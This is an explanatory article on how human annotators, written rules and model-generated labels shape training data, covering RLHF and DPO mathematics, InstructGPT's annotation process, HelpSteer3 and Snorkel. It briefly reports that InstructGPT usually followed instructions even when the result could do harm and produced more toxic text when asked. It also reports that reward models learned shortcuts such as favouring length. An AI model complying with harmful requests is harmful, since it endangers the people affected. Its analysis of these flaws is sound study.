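# Human participation and automation in building training data, and what each does to alignment with human intent

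## How people take part in building training data

Training data is the set of examples from which a machine-learning model learns. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input, such as an email, with a label, the answer the model should give, such as "spam". During training, a program compares the model's answers with the labels and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the difference. The model learns what people want from the spam filter only through these examples, so how well it matches their intent depends a good deal on who or what makes them.

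People can write and label training examples by hand, write rules or principles for a program to apply, or have a model do most of the labelling and check only some of its work. The main reason to move away from hand labelling is cost. The cost of annotators (people paid or asked to label, rank or write examples) grows with every example, whereas a written rule costs about the same whether it runs on a hundred emails or a million. But a rule may make mistakes that an annotator would notice immediately. For example, a rule that marks every email containing the word "invoice" as spam will throw out real invoices.

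### From human judgements to a trained language model

Most requests to language models have no single correct answer. These models first learn to continue text from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To narrow that gap, they trained their InstructGPT models further on examples that people wrote and ranked.

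Such training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Annotators write good responses to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. Writing the responses is slow because the annotator has to be able to produce a good answer.

Comparing is often easier than writing, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and so developers also collect preference pairs: one prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the better one. A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any response a score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

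P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. The formula also assumes that everyone shares one scale of quality and that disagreements are random. If half the annotators firmly prefer short answers and the other half firmly prefer long ones, their choices split evenly, and the reward model gives both kinds of answer the same score, as it would if the annotators had no preference.

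In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards higher scores. Developers subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts far from the SFT model, partly because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to the ones people compared.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For the RLHF objective, each reward function has one best language model, and one can run the relation backwards and write the score of a response y in terms of that model:

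r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here π(y) is the probability that the model gives to the response, π_ref(y) is the probability under the SFT model, and β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the two close. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving only probabilities that a computer can calculate directly. Training on the resulting formula raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes this objective as the foundation of modern preference methods. It may not always be a full substitute for the longer route, since *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the two as equivalent only under an assumption that usually stays implicit. The choice between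 them matters less for human participation, because both learn from the same pairs and inherit any flaws in them.

This mathematics does not require a person to make the comparison. A language model can pick the better response using a written rubric in its prompt, and the resulting preference labels are called AI feedback. People then contribute the rubric, which Rafailov and colleagues call weak supervision. An LLM judge is a language model that compares or grades responses, either to label training data or to evaluate a finished model. Synthetic data is the broader term for any training examples or labels that a model produces.

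### A scale of participation

*Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey that Zha, Bhat and colleagues (2025) later published in *ACM Computing Surveys*, sorts these arrangements into methods that run automatically and methods that need people, and grades each group.

Automation has three levels. Programmatic automation processes data with fixed heuristics, like a script that deletes duplicate emails. Learning-based automation uses optimisation to find a strategy, such as which examples to keep. Pipeline automation tunes a series of steps together, such as cleaning, labelling and selection.

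People take part in building training data to three degrees. In full participation, people control the process and the method assists them, as in crowdsourcing, where many annotators label the examples. In partial participation, the method controls the process but needs steady or heavy human input. Active learning, in which a model selects the examples for people to label, is partial, and so is training on human feedback. In minimum participation, the method controls the process and uses human input only when needed. Data programming, in which people write short labelling rules (as in the Snorkel system), counts as minimum or partial.

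Zha and colleagues claim that less human participation on this scale saves labour, while more participation aligns the result better with people. They state this where they introduce the scheme and again near the end of the survey, but give no measurement in either place. The claim is plausible, for the reason the spam rule illustrates, but sorting methods by degree of participation cannot establish it. A test would have to vary the human share while keeping the task and the measure of alignment fixed, then compare the results.

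Comparisons of labelling methods in neighbouring fields can be inconclusive. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews methods for outlining objects in images, including a tool called RootPainter. In one experiment, two annotators spent equal time either labelling images densely or only correcting a model's mistakes. Measurements from the resulting models tracked the reference values about equally well (R² of 0.80 for corrections and 0.75 for dense labels), and the difference was not statistically significant. With two annotators and three datasets, the experiment cannot show that corrections are better or that the two methods are equal, but it gives no support to the idea that labelling everything must be better.

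Another problem with the scale is that it combines three separate questions: what people supply, how much of it they supply, and who or what triggers the consultation. The four methods are compared on each question below.

| Method | Degree in the survey | What people supply | How much | What triggers the consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourcing | Full | Labels | Grows with the dataset | A fixed plan: every example goes to annotators |
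| Active learning | Partial | Labels | Only the selected examples | The machine's selection rule |
| Human-feedback training | Partial | Written responses and comparisons | Large batches | The developers' schedule |
| Data programming | Minimum or partial | Labelling rules | A set of rules, with revisions | The person who decides to add or change a rule |

The last column makes the survey's order look a little strange. "Consults people only when needed" describes active learning fairly well, yet active learning sits under partial participation, presumably because the requests for input continue. In data programming, people write the rules beforehand, so the machine doesn't need to consult anyone. Human-feedback training also fits poorly under partial participation, which requires a steady supply of human input, because Zha and colleagues describe the human input to this kind of training as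 "one-time".

Other classifications start from control and have the same problem. *Interactive Training* (2025) puts the algorithm in control of active learning and the human expert in control of machine teaching, where the expert designs the sequence of tasks from which a model learns. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024) uses a similar division and places RLHF in a middle class, interactive learning, because people supply information frequently, which is hard to reconcile with the label "one-time". *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) argues more broadly that the machine controls the decision process in human-in-the-loop systems and people only guide it. These papers mostly cover the same methods, but they disagree because a single ranking can be based on only one of the three questions.

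The measured amount of human work also depends on the unit. Sporring describes Cellpose 2.0, a tool for outlining cells, where one annotator drew 167 objects by hand instead of 663 when the model started from earlier training and retrained between images. That is about three quarters fewer objects, but not necessarily three quarters less time, because correcting bad outlines takes time too. In an older experiment with a tool called Crayons, ten users trained an image classifier by painting examples. They reached the target accuracy in three to four minutes with an algorithm that updated slowly but generalised well, and needed more than ten minutes with one that updated fast. The users' task was the same in both conditions, so the time they needed depended in good part on the algorithm.

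### Intent, fidelity and where intent gets lost

The survey's phrase "better aligned" must be defined before anyone can test it. Human intent is what the people a system should serve want it to do, as distinct from the instructions or labels that represent it. Ouyang and colleagues include both explicit intentions, such as wanting an instruction followed, and implicit ones, such as not wanting to be misled. Fidelity is how closely labels, or a model trained on them, match that intent. Nobody can observe intent directly, so every measure of fidelity uses a stand-in, most commonly agreement with annotators.

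For example, an online furniture shop might want a model to draft replies to customers. A customer writes that the tracking page shows her table as delivered, but it hasn't come. One draft is a long apology with an explanation of the delivery policy. The other is two lines saying that the shop has opened a claim with the carrier and will send a new table if the old one hasn't arrived by Friday. The shop pays annotators to mark each draft as "helpful" or "not helpful". These labels are supposed to reflect what the customer wants, which is a table or her money back, but there are four places where they can fail to reflect it.

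**Choosing whom to ask.** The annotators have never bought anything from the shop and have to guess what a customer would want. The shop could ask its support managers, but they may find a reply helpful when it ends the conversation at little cost to the shop. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their own models follow the preferences of a particular set of people: mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, the researchers who instructed them, and the OpenAI customers whose prompts they used. They add that a customer's interests can conflict with those of the end user, as when a business wants a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. Adding more annotators from the wrong group does not solve this problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of that group's preferences.

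People write the guidelines that annotators follow, and the wording affects which replies annotators choose. If a shop's guideline defines a helpful reply as "polite, accurate and complete", the word "complete" favours long replies, so annotators who follow it carefully will choose the longer reply even when the customer would prefer the shorter one. Something similar may have happened with InstructGPT, which sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this came from their instruction to reward epistemic humility (admitting what one does not know). Labellers may have rewarded hedging in general, which the reward model then learned to favour.

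Annotators applying a guideline to an example will differ on questions such as whether a two-line reply is polite, and some will misread the message or be tired. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design among the influences on such judgements. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that an annotator's state shifts during the work and systematically distorts the labels, and that a reward model would then learn the distortion.

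But much of the variation is not error. In a close reading of 100 disputed examples from each of two preference datasets, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that people disagreed over how to organise a response, over taste, and over whether and how a model should refuse a request. According to figures in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), more than 30% of the examples in the datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2 contain disagreement, and pure annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Major public preference datasets still keep only one label per example, so the disagreement is lost before training begins. The cause of a disagreement can also be hard to identify. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates causes in the data, the task and the annotators but notes that they interact. An unclear task produces inconsistent labels, and a fault in the guideline can then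 be mistaken for carelessness.

**Generalising from the labels.** The shop has labels for a few thousand replies, but the model must handle messages that nobody labelled. If most of the replies marked "helpful" contain an apology, the model may learn to apologise. InstructGPT sometimes went along with questions that rested on a false premise, which Ouyang and colleagues tentatively attributed to the scarcity of such questions in the training data. Reinforcement learning can worsen the problem, because the model begins to write responses unlike those used to train the reward model. Sporring also warns that a model can predict the responses of a teacher, such as an annotator, without identifying what the teacher intended.

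Replacing annotators with a rule or an LLM judge mainly changes what applies the guideline. A program does not get tired, but the guideline keeps its faults, and somebody has still decided whose wishes count. The errors also become more consistent. Mistakes by many annotators partly cancel out over a large dataset, while a rule that mishandles a certain case does so every time, and a model learns consistent mistakes very well.

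### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of examples to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to read and easy to overrate, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected by chance if the two raters chose labels independently, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

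Suppose Ana and Ben each judge the same 100 replies for the furniture shop. Both mark 70 as helpful and 10 as not helpful. Ana alone marks another 10 as helpful, and Ben alone marks the last 10 as helpful. They agree on 80 replies, so Po is 0.80. Each marked 80 replies as helpful, so if their decisions were unrelated, both would choose "helpful" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the replies and "not helpful" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which makes Pe 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38.

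Ana and Ben then label another batch, which has more bad replies. They both mark 40 replies as helpful and 40 as not helpful, and they split on the remaining 20 as before. Raw agreement is still 80%, but because each now uses the two labels equally often, Pe drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.60. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells* gives 0.6 as the level that researchers generally regard as substantial agreement, but cautions that the meaning of a value depends on how common each label is.

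Percent agreement and kappa can differ greatly when one label is far more common than the others. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters filled in a checklist for 20 sets of medical records. One item had 97% agreement but a kappa of 0.027 (in Fleiss' version, which handles more than two raters). Nearly all the answers were the same, so nearly all of the agreement would be expected by chance. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one, without the share of each label, can easily misjudge how well the raters agree.

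Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If either response in a pair was equally likely to win and there were no ties, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa about 0.46. Agreement between humans is the natural baseline for judging a machine labeller. An LLM judge that matches a given annotator on 70% of pairs does nearly as well as a second annotator, who would match on about 73%.

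Measuring agreement between annotators mostly helps find problems in how they apply the guideline. It does little to reveal a bad guideline or a bad choice of annotators. If the shop's definition of "helpful" wrongly favours long replies, and Ana and Ben both follow it exactly, their kappa is 1 but the labels are still wrong. To discover the error, the shop would need evidence that doesn't come from its annotators, such as how many customers had to write in a second time.

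## InstructGPT: people write and rank the examples

InstructGPT is an early and influential case of training a language model on human judgements. OpenAI started from GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, and hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to prompts and rank models' responses. Ouyang and colleagues describe the hiring, instructions and data in enough detail to follow the human labour from start to finish.

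### Hiring and instructing the annotators

The researchers hired the contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked several responses to the same prompt, wrote responses to delicate prompts, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, aiming for at least 75% agreement, and graded the written responses out of 7, aiming for at least 6. They did not apply these cutoffs strictly, and they made the final choice subjectively.

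The screening therefore favoured people who judged as the researchers did. This makes the labels more consistent, but it also makes agreement among those who passed weak evidence of how anyone else would judge.

The contractors inferred what the user wanted from each prompt and skipped prompts that were too unclear. In a shared chat room, the researchers answered questions about hard cases, and they revised the written instructions during the project. For borderline cases, the instructions for the final evaluation suggested asking which response one would rather receive from a customer assistant.

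The instructions also set different priorities at different stages. When labelling training data, the contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Refusing harmful requests would have required difficult design decisions, which the researchers left for later. In the final evaluation, the contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the researchers "really care about". So even training labels that followed the instructions correctly departed from the researchers' own intent. The finished models usually follow instructions even when the result could do harm, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps the models' greatest limitation. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3 did.

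### From rankings to a reward model

At first the contractors wrote the prompts too, since customers rarely sent instructions to plain GPT-3. Once an early InstructGPT model was running, most new prompts came from customers who tried it on OpenAI's website. The training data had three parts:

| Stage | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | Contractors 11,295; customers 1,430 | A written response |
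| Reward model | 33,207 | Contractors 6,623; customers 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Customers | Nothing |

The first row somewhat overstates how much people wrote. Some contractors wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers turned it into multiple training prompts by sampling different examples each time.

One ranking produces many preference pairs. A contractor who ranks four responses as A, B, C, D has implicitly compared A with B, A with C, and so on, for six pairs. Nine responses give 36 pairs. Before the researchers dropped ties, the 33,207 rankings would have yielded about 199,000 pairs if every prompt had four responses, or about 1.2 million if every prompt had nine.

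The reward model learned from these pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula. For each ranking, training reduced this quantity:

loss = − average over the pairs of log sigmoid( r(preferred) − r(other) )

If the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, the pair contributes about 0.31 to the average loss. If it scores that response 1 point lower, the pair contributes about 1.31. Training reduces the average loss, so it pushes the two scores towards the contractor's order.

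However, the pairs from one ranking are not independent. A ranking of nine responses produces 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a ranking together. A contractor's misreading of one prompt can also affect all 36 pairs, and because of the cost, no second contractor checked most comparisons.

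In the reinforcement-learning stage, the reward model scored about 256,000 responses from each language model, and no person labelled any of them. There was one human ranking for roughly every eight scored responses. The researchers used the same reward model for all three sizes of InstructGPT, so across one run at each size there was one ranking for about every 23 scored responses. Counting pairs instead of rankings gives a higher ratio, between 0.8 and 4.7 pairs per scored response in a single run, but the pairs from each ranking share a contractor and a prompt.

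So even InstructGPT, which used a lot of human labour, relied on a reward model for most of its judgements. People had mostly ranked responses from the supervised models, and the reward model had to extend their preferences to the responses the language model wrote later.

### What the labels achieved

The main test used prompts from customers whose prompts had not appeared in the training data. Contractors who had not written the prompts compared the responses. They preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points. Giving GPT-3 a prompt with examples of good behaviour lowered this to 71%.

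Results on other measures were more mixed. On tasks such as summarising, where a response should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but did no better without that request. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

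The roughly 13,000 demonstrations were more useful than much larger public datasets because they resembled the work that customers wanted done. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections that turn existing language tasks into instructions. On customers' prompts, both models did worse than the one trained only on the demonstrations, and contractors preferred the full InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Classification and question answering, which are common in public datasets, made up only about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

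The contractors who judged these models had also supplied the training data, so InstructGPT could have won by learning their particular tastes. To check, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had labelled no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. Its members agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more than the 73% among the training contractors.

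The researchers then split the training contractors into five groups, repeatedly trained reward models on four of them, and tested how well the models predicted the fifth group's choices. Accuracy was 69.6% on the omitted group and 72.4% on the groups used for training, so the reward models learned mostly shared preferences and a small part that was specific to their annotators. But the new annotators came from the same two suppliers, and the omitted groups had worked under the same instructions. These tests show that the results hold when the annotators change, but don't show whether they would hold under a different guideline or for a much broader group of users.

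### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues claim to have aligned InstructGPT with the preferences of the contractors, researchers and customers involved, not with human values in general. Only 19 contractors answered an anonymous survey about themselves. About three quarters of them were under 35, and almost 90% had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

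The customers were not representative either. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks. The contractors couldn't see how a customer meant to use a response, which limited how well they could judge it. Ouyang and colleagues say that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, and that the average preference may sometimes be the wrong target. If a text mainly affects a minority group, for example, one might give more weight to annotators from that group. They also suggest models that different groups could adapt to their own values, but note that someone would still have to decide which groups to include.

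### What annotators overlook

All of this treats the annotator's judgement as the standard. There may be no better standard for matters of taste, but a factual claim is true or false regardless of what the annotator thinks, and checking it takes effort.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how well annotators notice such errors. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of 900 responses from 1 to 5. A separate group marked whether each response contained any of ten kinds of error, such as repetition, a needless refusal or a false statement. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusals lowered it most, while false statements and statements that misrepresented the user's request lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalize refusals much more than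 false statements.

The annotators also found it hard to judge one quality at a time. Some responses in the test belonged to a different prompt. Annotators rated these lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though they had been told to judge factual truth regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form a quick overall impression, which then influences their answers to specific questions.

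In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. They collected judgements on 1,500 responses and checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. Crowd workers missed some factual errors, and missed more when the response sounded confident. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

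Confidence and overall quality scores were strongly correlated (0.68). This correlation alone doesn't establish that confidence misled anyone, because a better response may have good reason to sound confident. The comparison with the researchers' fact checks is better evidence, though imperfect because the researchers were testing their own hypothesis. The evidence that training makes the problem worse is weaker. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more confident than Cohere's Command model at the same quality score, but the two models differed in many other ways.

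These results qualify the InstructGPT findings. The 85% preference rate is good evidence of what annotators liked but weaker evidence of accuracy. The separate count of made-up information is more useful for judging accuracy. Hosking and colleagues propose training and paying a selected pool of annotators, or collecting several judgements and combining them carefully.

### Crowd workers who use language models

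Wide access to chatbots creates another problem for human labels, because paid annotators can have a chatbot do the task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) looked for this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In June 2023 they paid workers a dollar each to summarise abstracts of medical papers, and obtained 46 usable summaries from 44 workers.

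To find the machine-written ones, they trained a classifier on human summaries from an earlier study of the same task and on 320 summaries they generated with ChatGPT. It identified about 99% of test summaries correctly. It classed 21 of the 46 new summaries as synthetic with a probability cutoff of 50%, and 15 with a cutoff of 98%. These counts produced the published estimate that 33% to 46% of summaries involved a language model.

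The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which gave them a partial check on the classifier. Workers typed five summaries without pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Thirteen pasted summaries shared less than a tenth of their text with the original abstract, and the classifier labelled ten of these as synthetic, which is consistent with workers pasting text from a chatbot.

The sample is small, and the 95% confidence intervals are 20% to 45% for the strict cutoff and 31% to 61% for the looser one. Summarising is also unusually easy to delegate. The result is most relevant to written demonstrations, because an annotator can paste the instructions into a chatbot and copy the answer back. It doesn't measure how often annotators ask a chatbot which of two responses is better. If they do so often, a test of an LLM judge against "human" labels would partly compare one language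 model with another, and would overstate how well the judge agrees with people.

Researchers soon tried to stop the practice as well as measure it, as in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). Companies that supply annotators have also responded, including the two that worked on a large NVIDIA dataset in 2024 and 2025.

### HelpSteer3-Preference: stricter rules and specialist annotators

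*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a public collection of 40,476 preference examples. It involved more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, far more than InstructGPT did. Scale AI managed the annotators for general questions, science and programming, and Translated, a translation company, managed those for 13 languages other than English. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, programming annotators needed software engineering experience, and multilingual annotators needed to be fluent in the language.

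Three to five people independently compared each pair of responses. They used a six-point scale, from the first response being much better to the second being much better, or marked both as invalid, and they explained the choice in a sentence or two. The guidelines told them to consider overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and to slightly prefer the shorter response only when the two were otherwise tied. They could use a search engine to check facts but not a language model, and both suppliers took measures to enforce the ban.

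Agreement was very high. The weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones, was 0.89 overall and 0.86 for the multilingual part. The 0.89 is not directly comparable with InstructGPT's 73%, because the two figures come from different measures and scales, and the researchers calculated the 0.89 after removing much of the disagreement. For each example they kept the three annotations closest to one another, and they discarded the example if even those three lay more than two points apart.

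If five annotators give scores of −2, −1, 2, 2 and 3, where a positive score favours the second response, the procedure keeps 2, 2 and 3 and records that the second response is better. It discards the scores of the two people who preferred the first response. Keeping the three closest scores out of five would raise agreement even if everyone answered at random. Wang and colleagues attribute the high agreement figure partly to this filtering, and also to strict recruitment and quality control.

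The previous dataset in the series, *HelpSteer2* (2024), gives an idea of how much such measures can change agreement. Kappa for its helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control that included keeping the three closest annotations. The supplier and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations in the process. Some of the excluded work was surely careless, but agreement alone can't distinguish a careless annotator from a careful one with an unusual opinion.

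The stricter rules seem to have changed what annotators pay attention to, or at least what they write down. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to sort annotators' written reasons for their choices. Only 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned a response's agreement with the user, while 90.1% mentioned qualities close to those in the guidelines. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidance worked. But annotators who have learned which reasons are considered good will tend to give them, and Hosking and colleagues doubt that such explanations fully reveal an annotator's biases.

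Tests of the HelpSteer3 reward models support some of that doubt. In one test, the models had to choose between a correct response and one with a deliberate error. When both responses were short, the model trained on the English-language data chose the correct one 84.6% of the time. When the wrong response was long, its accuracy fell to 59.8%. The accuracy of the model trained on the multilingual data fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. So a reward model can learn a strong preference for length even when the guidelines tell annotators to prefer the shorter response in a tie. This could happen without annotators rewarding length for its own sake. If longer responses were usually more complete, the model could have learned length as a shortcut.

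Annotators from the two suppliers also used the scale differently. Those from Scale AI mostly gave firm judgements, while those from Translated more often called one response only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the suppliers may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

More labels did not reliably give a better reward model either. On RM-Bench, which includes the length test, the model trained on only the 8,063 multilingual examples scored 82.4%, while the model trained on all the data, about five times as many examples, scored 78.5%. On JudgeBench, they scored 69.4% and 68.9%, and a model trained on only the English-language data scored 73.7%. The three sets differ in language, supplier and subject as well as size, so these scores can't isolate the effect of quantity. But they show that adding carefully collected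 human labels can lower a score when the labels train the model in conflicting habits.

Guidelines could have a similar effect. Annotators of programming tasks had to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their labels scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's programming questions, where only correctness counts and guessing would give 50%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the emphasis on style caused the low score. That may not be the full explanation, because a model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, which had excluded programming prompts, also scored 54.8%.

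### Human labels at leading developers

Companies with the strongest language models still use human annotation. In 2025, Wang and colleagues cited recruitment by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, directly or through suppliers, as evidence that specialist labels were still valuable. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online book that covers models from 2026, synthetic responses have largely replaced human-written ones for supervised fine-tuning, because strong models now write better answers than most people can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Writing responses was the most demanding part of InstructGPT's procedure for each contractor.

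It is less clear whether synthetic preference pairs can replace human ones. According to Lambert, synthetic preferences perform about as well as human ones in academic work, yet leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. People are also still needed to write benchmarks and establish correct answers.

Both accounts come from outside the companies they describe, and recruitment is an imprecise measure. A specialist may be hired to write test questions rather than compare responses, and a job advertisement doesn't show how many labels a developer buys or what share of its preference pairs a person has seen. A company that sees this data as an advantage also has good reason to keep those numbers private.

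## Snorkel: people write labelling rules

The annotators for InstructGPT and HelpSteer3 had to look at every example they labelled. In data programming, an expert instead writes labelling rules, and a computer applies them. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (*Data Programming*, 2016) proposed this for tasks where labelling needs expertise, such as finding sentences in medical papers that say a gene causes a disease. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (*Snorkel*, 2017) built a complete system around the idea.

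The expert writes labelling functions, which are short programs that take an example and either vote for a label or abstain. One function in the Snorkel paper checks whether the word "causes" appears between a chemical and a disease in a sentence. If it does, the function votes that the sentence reports a causal link when the chemical comes first, and votes against when the disease comes first. Otherwise it abstains. Other functions look up the pair in a medical database or pass on the prediction of an older classifier.

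Labelling functions make mistakes and contradict one another. A label model estimates how accurate each one is and merges their votes into a probability for each example. A classifier then trains on these probabilities, so a label with 60% probability influences it much less than one with 99%.

The classifier can learn to use clues that no labelling function checks for. One sentence in the chemical task describes a muscle disease "presenting as weakness after magnesium administration". All 33 functions abstained on it, but the classifier correctly identified magnesium as the cause.

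### Weighing the votes

The simplest label model assumes that the functions err independently: for a given true label, a mistake by one function makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. If both labels are equally common and a function is equally accurate on each, Bayes' rule says that its vote multiplies the odds of a label by p / (1 − p), where p is the function's accuracy. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

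log-odds of "spam" = (sum of w over votes for "spam") − (sum of w over votes for "not spam"), where w = log( p / (1 − p) )

A function that is right half the time gets a weight of 0, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 2.20. A function adds nothing when it abstains.

*The Lean Data Scientist* (2022) mentions three clues for a spam filter: a link, a request for money, and whether the sender is in the user's contacts. Suppose each clue becomes a function that votes on every email, and a message from a friend's address contains a link and asks for a bank transfer.

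| Function | Accuracy | Vote | Contribution to the log-odds of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 0.60 | Spam | +0.41 |
| Money | 0.80 | Spam | +1.39 |
| Contacts | 0.90 | Not spam | −2.20 |

A majority vote would label the message spam, two to one. But the contacts function has more weight than the other two combined, so the weighted votes add up to about −0.4, which is a 40% probability of spam.

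Now suppose the author adds a function that looks for bank details, and it votes the same way as the money function on every email. It contributes no new evidence, but a model that assumes the functions are independent counts the same clue twice and adds another 1.39. This raises the total to about 0.98 and the probability of spam to 73%, which changes the label to spam.

The label model can infer the accuracies in the table from how often the functions agree. For two independent functions with accuracies p and q, the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). For the three original functions, this difference is 0.12 for link and money, 0.16 for link and contacts, and 0.48 for money and contacts. These three numbers are enough to calculate 0.16 × 0.48 / 0.12 = 0.64, which is the square of 2p − 1 for the contacts function. So 2p − 1 is 0.8 and p is 0.9.

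An accuracy of 0.1 would fit the numbers equally well, because three functions that are usually wrong agree as often as three that are usually right. We therefore have to assume that the functions are mostly better than chance. Snorkel's calculation is more general. It chooses the accuracies that make the whole table of votes most probable, but it relies on the same information.

The 2016 paper proves that, under demanding conditions and with a fixed number of labelling functions, adding unlabelled examples reduces the classifier's error at the same rate as adding labelled ones would. The conditions are that the label model describes the votes correctly and that the votes contain all the information that the example's other features provide about its label.

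Users often break the first condition by writing near-copies of their own functions. In an extreme example from Ratner and colleagues, five of ten functions are identical and no better than a coin toss, while the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the copies are 100% accurate and the good functions 50%, because the copies always agree. Snorkel therefore looks for pairs of functions that agree more than their accuracies would explain, and includes these dependencies in its model.

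Weighting the votes helps only moderately. Across six tasks in the Snorkel paper, it improved the final classifier by 5.8% on average compared with an unweighted average of the votes. When few examples receive conflicting votes, weighting can change few labels, and when each example receives very many votes, the majority is usually right. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, found that majority vote matched or slightly outperformed Snorkel's label model in nearly all comparisons. So the quality of the labelling functions probably matters more than how their votes are combined.

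### Rules against hand labelling

The Snorkel researchers invited 15 people, mostly from biomedical fields, to a two-day workshop to test whether experts could write useful labelling functions quickly. All could program in Python, but 40% had little or no experience of machine learning. On the first day they had about seven hours of instruction and practice, including 2.5 hours to write functions that find married couples in news articles. One participant chose not to write any functions.

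The researchers scored the resulting classifiers by F1, which is high only if both precision (the share of reported couples that are correct) and recall (the share of actual couples found) are high. The participants' classifiers averaged 30.4. Classifiers trained on about 2,500 hand labels, the number a crowd worker could produce in seven hours at ten seconds each, averaged 20.9. Eight participants matched or beat the hand-labelling result, and the best reached 48.7.

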